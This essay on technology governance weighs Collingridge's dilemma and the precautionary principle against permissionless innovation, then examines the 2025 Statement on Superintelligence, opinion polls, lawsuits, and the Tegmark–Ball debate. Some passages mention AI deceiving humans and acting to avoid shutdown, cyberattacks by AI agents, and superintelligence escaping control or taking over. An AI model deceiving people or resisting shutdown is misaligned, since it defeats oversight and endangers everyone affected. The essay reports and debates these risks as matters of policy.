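In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a problem with both waiting and going ahead. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

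The dilemma casts doubt on two numbers in the example. A moratorium may not reveal whether the technology is worth +100 or −200, because the important effects appear only after years of use. And people who go ahead may be unable to limit the loss to 20, because by then companies, workers and customers depend on the technology. If they fail to stop the harm, the loss is 200, so going ahead beats the moratorium only if the chance of stopping in time is above about 94 percent. At 90 percent, going ahead is worth +31, which is less than the moratorium is worth.

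Leaded gasoline fits this pattern. The 1924 bans caused little disruption but rested on thin evidence, and by the time the evidence was overwhelming, cars around the world ran on the fuel. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much a country can lose by refusing a technology late when it turns out to be better than the alternative. Cambridge seems to have avoided most of the dilemma by pausing only the riskier experiments for a few months.

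According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies to keep control of technology by choosing technologies whose mistakes they could correct, and by keeping several options available so that they would not depend on any one. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones, since a country can close one of 50 small power stations much more easily than one of two giant ones. In the example, this would mean spending money early to bring the cost of stopping down toward 20. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to control a technology. The assumption about timing is easy to question, because people sometimes do know enough early. Paul Baran told Congress in 1966 how to protect data on computer networks, long before most people had used one.

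### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle and its main rival, permissionless innovation, are both rules about what to do before the evidence is complete. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, has a stronger version that covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

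Sunstein considers the weak versions sensible. He would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, and stronger evidence might justify a public warning or regulation. But he argues that the strong version is useless because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Testing new drugs for longer protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for the drugs. In the example, going ahead risks a loss of 200, but a ban risks losing a benefit of 100, which might be lives saved. Even the moratorium risks losing 30.

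This objection depends on treating a lost benefit as a risk like any other. A defender of the principle can reply that exposing people to a danger is worse than leaving them without a benefit. That reply is reasonable when a government declines to fund a drug, but weaker when it forbids a dying patient to take one. If the principle covers only new harms, it does give some guidance, since it rules out going ahead when nobody can undo the harm. But it gives no basis for choosing between the moratorium and the permanent ban, because neither causes new harm, even though the moratorium is worth 35 more.

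However, Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Voters with that preference might choose the moratorium even when they could stop the harm for 20, giving up 5 on average so that they never lose anything. Sunstein accepts that people have such preferences but doesn't think they justify the strong principle, because there can still be risks on both sides.

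Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, instead puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance. His default is "innovation allowed" unless they make a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm. His main argument is that people learn by trial and error. Following the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, he argues that requiring people to know how something will turn out before they try it would stop them from trying anything, and that existing dangers would continue because nobody would find the inventions that reduce them.

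A higher burden of proof blocks more bad technologies but also more good ones, much as requiring more approvals does. Suppose a single regulator is as accurate as each of the five countries and allows any technology it estimates to be worth more than zero. It lets through 69 percent of good technologies and 31 percent of bad ones. If it requires an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero, as a strong precautionary rule might, those figures fall to 31 and 7 percent. If it blocks only technologies it estimates to be at least one standard deviation below zero, which is closer to Thierer's approach, the figures are 93 and 69 percent. The best rule depends on how much harm the bad technologies do and whether anyone can stop them afterwards.

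Thierer's approach therefore suits the second column of the earlier table, where people notice the harm and stop it before losing much. It works well for most apps and household gadgets, since a bad one usually disappoints its buyers and disappears. People may also discover uses nobody had thought of when they made their first estimates, an advantage the examples leave out.

Thierer does accept precaution where the harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and mentions limits on owning uranium and bazookas. But some of the worst harms don't meet all of these conditions. Lead from gasoline damaged children's brains permanently, but slowly and invisibly. The vaccine virus with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone threatens catastrophic and irreversible harm, but Thierer also lists "highly improbable" harms among those that generally don't justify precaution. He would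 have regulators compare costs and benefits in each case, and eight million expected deaths would probably justify precaution in this one. Regulators could not use trial and error here, and Max Tegmark also considers it too dangerous a way to learn about the most powerful technologies.

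## The same argument in the dispute over superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would rule out trial and error for this kind of AI. By October 22, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Fortune, 2025). The number of signatories later passed 32,000.

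Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition better than the second. The buy-in condition demands more than an ordinary veto because it keeps a technology banned until the public approves, rather than allowing it unless the public stops it. Suppose 40 percent of people favor a technology, 20 percent oppose it and 40 percent have no opinion. A referendum to ban it would lose by two to one, but 40 percent is hardly strong buy-in, so the statement's rule would keep the ban in place. The statement also does not specify how anyone would measure buy-in, or whether "the public" means Americans or everyone on Earth.

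### What the polls asked

FLI released a poll along with the statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It added that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Their answers were:

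| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The split between the first two rows comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from FLI. FLI adds the two rows to get its headline figure of 64 percent. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes 5 percent as supporting the status quo, and these are the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark used this figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That 95 percent includes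 people who were unsure or preferred normal business processes, as well as people who want a ban. The 16 percent in the last row is a better measure of how many would let companies carry on.

When asked who should decide whether and how to develop such AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, followed closely by national agencies. That supports the statement's first condition more than its second. Many respondents also seem to have liked almost any kind of regulation. About 73 percent wanted to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, but the much looser option of regulating it like software was at least as popular as an immediate pause.

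The poll gives some evidence that ignorance doesn't explain the caution. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent gave one of the two most cautious answers, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest. But the quiz marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid a shutdown, so people who follow warnings about AI would tend to score well. People who work in AI were also the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 percent.

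Newer polls have found similar worries. In September 2026, 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The same month, 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Common Dreams reported that voters in a Data for Progress poll backed, by 68 to 25 percent, a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

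Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Safeguards are more popular than bans. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm each other.

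These results are consistent if most people want slower development and some proof of safety, while a smaller group wants superintelligence never to exist. Someone who quotes only one poll can make the public seem to demand either a ban or safety checks, depending on the poll.

### Whether earlier technologies would have passed

One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology had ever started out with public buy-in. The reader predicted that the statement would hold back AI more or less forever, or until secret military projects or Chinese ones made the ban pointless.

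The reader is right that the airplane and the ARPANET would have failed the statement's test of strong public support. The reader blames moral panics, but obscurity seems the better explanation. Hardly anyone knew what the Wrights were building in 1903 or had heard of the ARPANET in 1969, so neither project could have had strong public support. The airplane might well have passed by 1910, after huge crowds had watched it fly, but under the statement's rule the Wrights could not have built the machine that won those crowds over. A ban on development also prevents the demonstrations that usually create public support. This is a real drawback of the rule, though people can judge superintelligence partly from the weaker AI they already use.

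The journalist Sigal Samuel answered a broader version of the objection in a 2024 essay for Vox. The claim she considers is that the public is too ignorant to tell inventors how to innovate. People often support it with a line that Henry Ford probably never said, that customers would have asked him for faster horses. Samuel grants that a few individuals decided on the printing press, the telegraph and the internet without asking anyone, but she has several answers:

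- The fact that inventors used to decide alone doesn't make it right. It was also hard to consult a whole society before mass communication existed.
- Those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity or put it under the control of another species. For the few that could do harm on that scale, governments agreed on oversight, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.
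- The public doesn't have to settle technical details. It can decide on a general direction, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all.

The point about mass communication is weak for the airplane, since Americans in 1903 had daily newspapers and national elections. The treaties are better evidence, because they show that governments can restrict a technology they consider too dangerous. But diplomats negotiated them, and no public voted on whether to build the bomb. And the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after signing the biological weapons treaty.

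Samuel's last answer fits the research on lay and expert judgments of risk. But whether a kind of AI should exist depends partly on how dangerous it is, and experts disagree about that. She could also have objected that the Ford line is about what customers would think to ask for, while a veto only requires the public to accept or reject what someone else has thought of.

Samuel also rejects the idea that people consent to superintelligence by using today's AI. Many people want a program that translates or drafts emails, but polls suggest that most do not want a machine that outperforms humans at everything. As with the internet, using one product is poor evidence that people agreed to another.

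### Cars, drugs and hydrogen bombs

Tegmark and Dean Ball debated the statement on Shapira's program in November 2025, and both relied heavily on precedent. Tegmark accepted that learning from accidents had worked for cars, because society added seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits after many people died. But he argued that technology keeps getting more powerful, and that above some threshold of power one mistake is too many. He gave the example of hydrogen bombs, which nobody would sell in supermarkets and regulate only after a nuclear winter. He put self-driving cars and protein-folding software below the threshold and superintelligence far above it.

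Ball gave a careful version of the argument from history. He wanted to regulate AI much as the United States has regulated computers, software and the internet, which he said had "made our lives so much better". He described a process in which companies build a technology, courts deal with the harms, and standards gradually emerge from experience. He argued that when officials write the standards first, they tend to make them unrealistic and burdensome, and to lock in their own assumptions. His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges drugs by average results in large groups of patients and so, he argued, is poorly suited to handling treatments tailored to one person.

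Ball also worried about who would use the rules. A panel that included union representatives might block a safe and very useful model because it would replace many workers, even if nobody thought it could take over the world. Ball said he wouldn't worry about the outcome if the Supreme Court voted on each new model and considered only whether it was likely to take over, because he expected the vote to be 0 to 9. But he feared that decisions would not stay limited to that question.

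Tegmark's account of the signatories partly supports this fear. Mullen worried about losing control of AI, but others objected to a future in which workers depend on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Only loss of control is clearly the kind of imposed risk that Andy Masley, for instance, would let a majority refuse. But people whose interests are threatened can also defend a harmful product, as the makers of leaded gasoline did, and AI companies have much to lose from regulation.

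Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with the worst cases. No company could pay for a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. But he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it did.

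Thalidomide is a good example, but Tegmark got the facts wrong. He said that American women took it for morning sickness and that more than 100,000 American babies were born without arms or legs. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, and the largest number were in West Germany, where it went on sale in 1957. The FDA did not approve it at the time. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety from 1960 until the company withdrew the application in 1962. Doctors had given out samples in the meantime, and the FDA identified 17 affected children in the United States, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

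The correct history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version did, because a demand for evidence before sale protected most Americans. The refusal wasn't permanent, since the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. But Kelsey was a physician and pharmacologist, so this was an expert's veto under a law passed by Congress. It is weak evidence of whether the public would have refused the right drugs.

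In the debate, Tegmark likewise argued mostly for an expert veto. He wanted an "FDA for AI" that would review new systems much as the FDA reviews medicines. He brought up polls mainly as a source of political will to create such an agency. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. Tegmark explained that the statement was deliberately vague, and that specialists could work out the law once enough people agreed on the goal.

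Ball's other objection applies to expert and public vetoes alike. He argued that no one can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only a sanctioned group may do that, the group could become a monopoly or a global cartel, and this could lead to tyranny, the outcome Ball feared most. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had asked for a permanent ban. He was bothered by the promise to lift the ban, which the statement's supporters probably meant as a compromise.

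Tegmark pointed out that a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before it may start building a reactor, so safety work can begin on paper. That is a fair reply for reactors, because engineers understand reactor physics well. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Tegmark would take this as a reason to wait, but waiting helps only if researchers can learn to do the calculation without building the machine.

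### Attempts to refuse so far

The local bans on data centers that American voters approved in November 2026 are the clearest binding refusals so far. But the voters were mostly worried about local matters such as electricity costs, not superintelligence. They also could not have stopped superintelligence with local bans, because a company that needs one site and has 100 to choose from can lose 40 and still build the same system. The votes do show that people will use a veto when they have one, even against a well-funded industry.

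On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

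The complaint calls the development of superintelligence an unlawful business practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, no court had ruled on it and none of the companies had filed a response.

The plaintiffs also use precedent when they say in their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. That is roughly true of medicines and reactors today, but it has not always been true of other industries. Carmakers sold cars to Americans for about 70 years before Congress authorized federal safety standards in 1966.

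The lawsuit resembles the landowners' suits against early airports more than a vote. A few unelected plaintiffs want a judge to stop something for everyone, under a law that legislators did not write with AI in mind. Like Judge Hahn in *Swetland*, the Ohio airport case, a California judge may be reluctant to act on harm that hasn't happened yet. But an airport's neighbors could return to court after a month of noise, while the plaintiffs here fear an irreversible disaster.

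Elected officials have also gone to court, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

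After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The pause may have stopped more than any of the votes, but OpenAI chose it and can reverse it. Congress could impose a veto on all American developers at once, but so far it has not regulated the technology.

### Which parts of the analogies carry over

The precedents differ from one another as much as they differ from superintelligence. The last row of the table describes superintelligence as proponents of a ban expect it to be.

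| Technology | Could people recover from a mistake? | Who bore the risk? | Who could build it? | Could people opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early airplanes | Yes, after most crashes | Fliers and people below | Small workshops in several countries | Passengers could, people below could not |
| Computer networks | Mostly, though leaked data stays leaked | Users and people in the files | Universities, companies and governments | Less and less |
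| Cars | Yes, by changing the rules after deaths | Drivers and everyone near a road | Many companies | Only partly |
| Thalidomide | Sales could stop, but the injuries were permanent | Unborn children | A few drug companies | Mothers could, but did not know the danger |
| Hydrogen bombs | Not from a large war | Nearly everyone | A few governments | No |
| Superintelligence | Perhaps never | Everyone | A handful of companies, for now | No |

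The comparison with the airplane is weak when it comes to who would bear the risk. A farmer under a flight path could not opt out of the danger, but the worst likely accident would kill the people in the plane and some of those below. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people who had never used it, in countries that had no say in building it. In this respect, it is more like the hydrogen bomb, or the vaccine virus that spreads by itself.

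The small number of developers makes refusal easier to enforce than it would have been for the airplane, which two bicycle makers could build with their own money. The November lawsuit names only five companies, but all of them are American, and Ball doubts that other countries would cooperate with a ban. Tegmark thinks China's leaders would never let a company build something that could overthrow them. His evidence is thin. He said that Elon Musk warned Chinese officials about superintelligence in 2023 and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month, but China already had rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022. His argument from the leaders' own interests is better, though it assumes they would recognize the danger in time.

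Tegmark and Ball disagree most about reversibility. One argument for a ban is that a later government can lift it if it proves mistaken, with the loss of some years of benefits, while a mistake in building superintelligence may leave no later government to correct it. Ball disputes both points. He expects AI to advance gradually enough for society to adapt, and he thinks a licensing system could entrench a ruling group that people could not easily remove.

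Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments impose no safety rules. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, even Ball's figure would mean 800,000 expected deaths. But about 60 million people die every year, so if having superintelligence a year earlier prevented 2 percent of one year's deaths, it would save 1.2 million people. By Ball's estimate, then, a ban could easily cause more deaths than it prevents, but by Tegmark's, no plausible benefit from having superintelligence a year earlier comes close to justifying the risk.

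Ball drew some of his confidence from the past. People have long used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, he said, and none of these loops ran out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of the loop and set its pace, which would no longer be true if machines could do the research themselves. Ball's record also has a selection effect because, as Tegmark pointed out, nobody would be here to discuss it if a technology had already caused human extinction.
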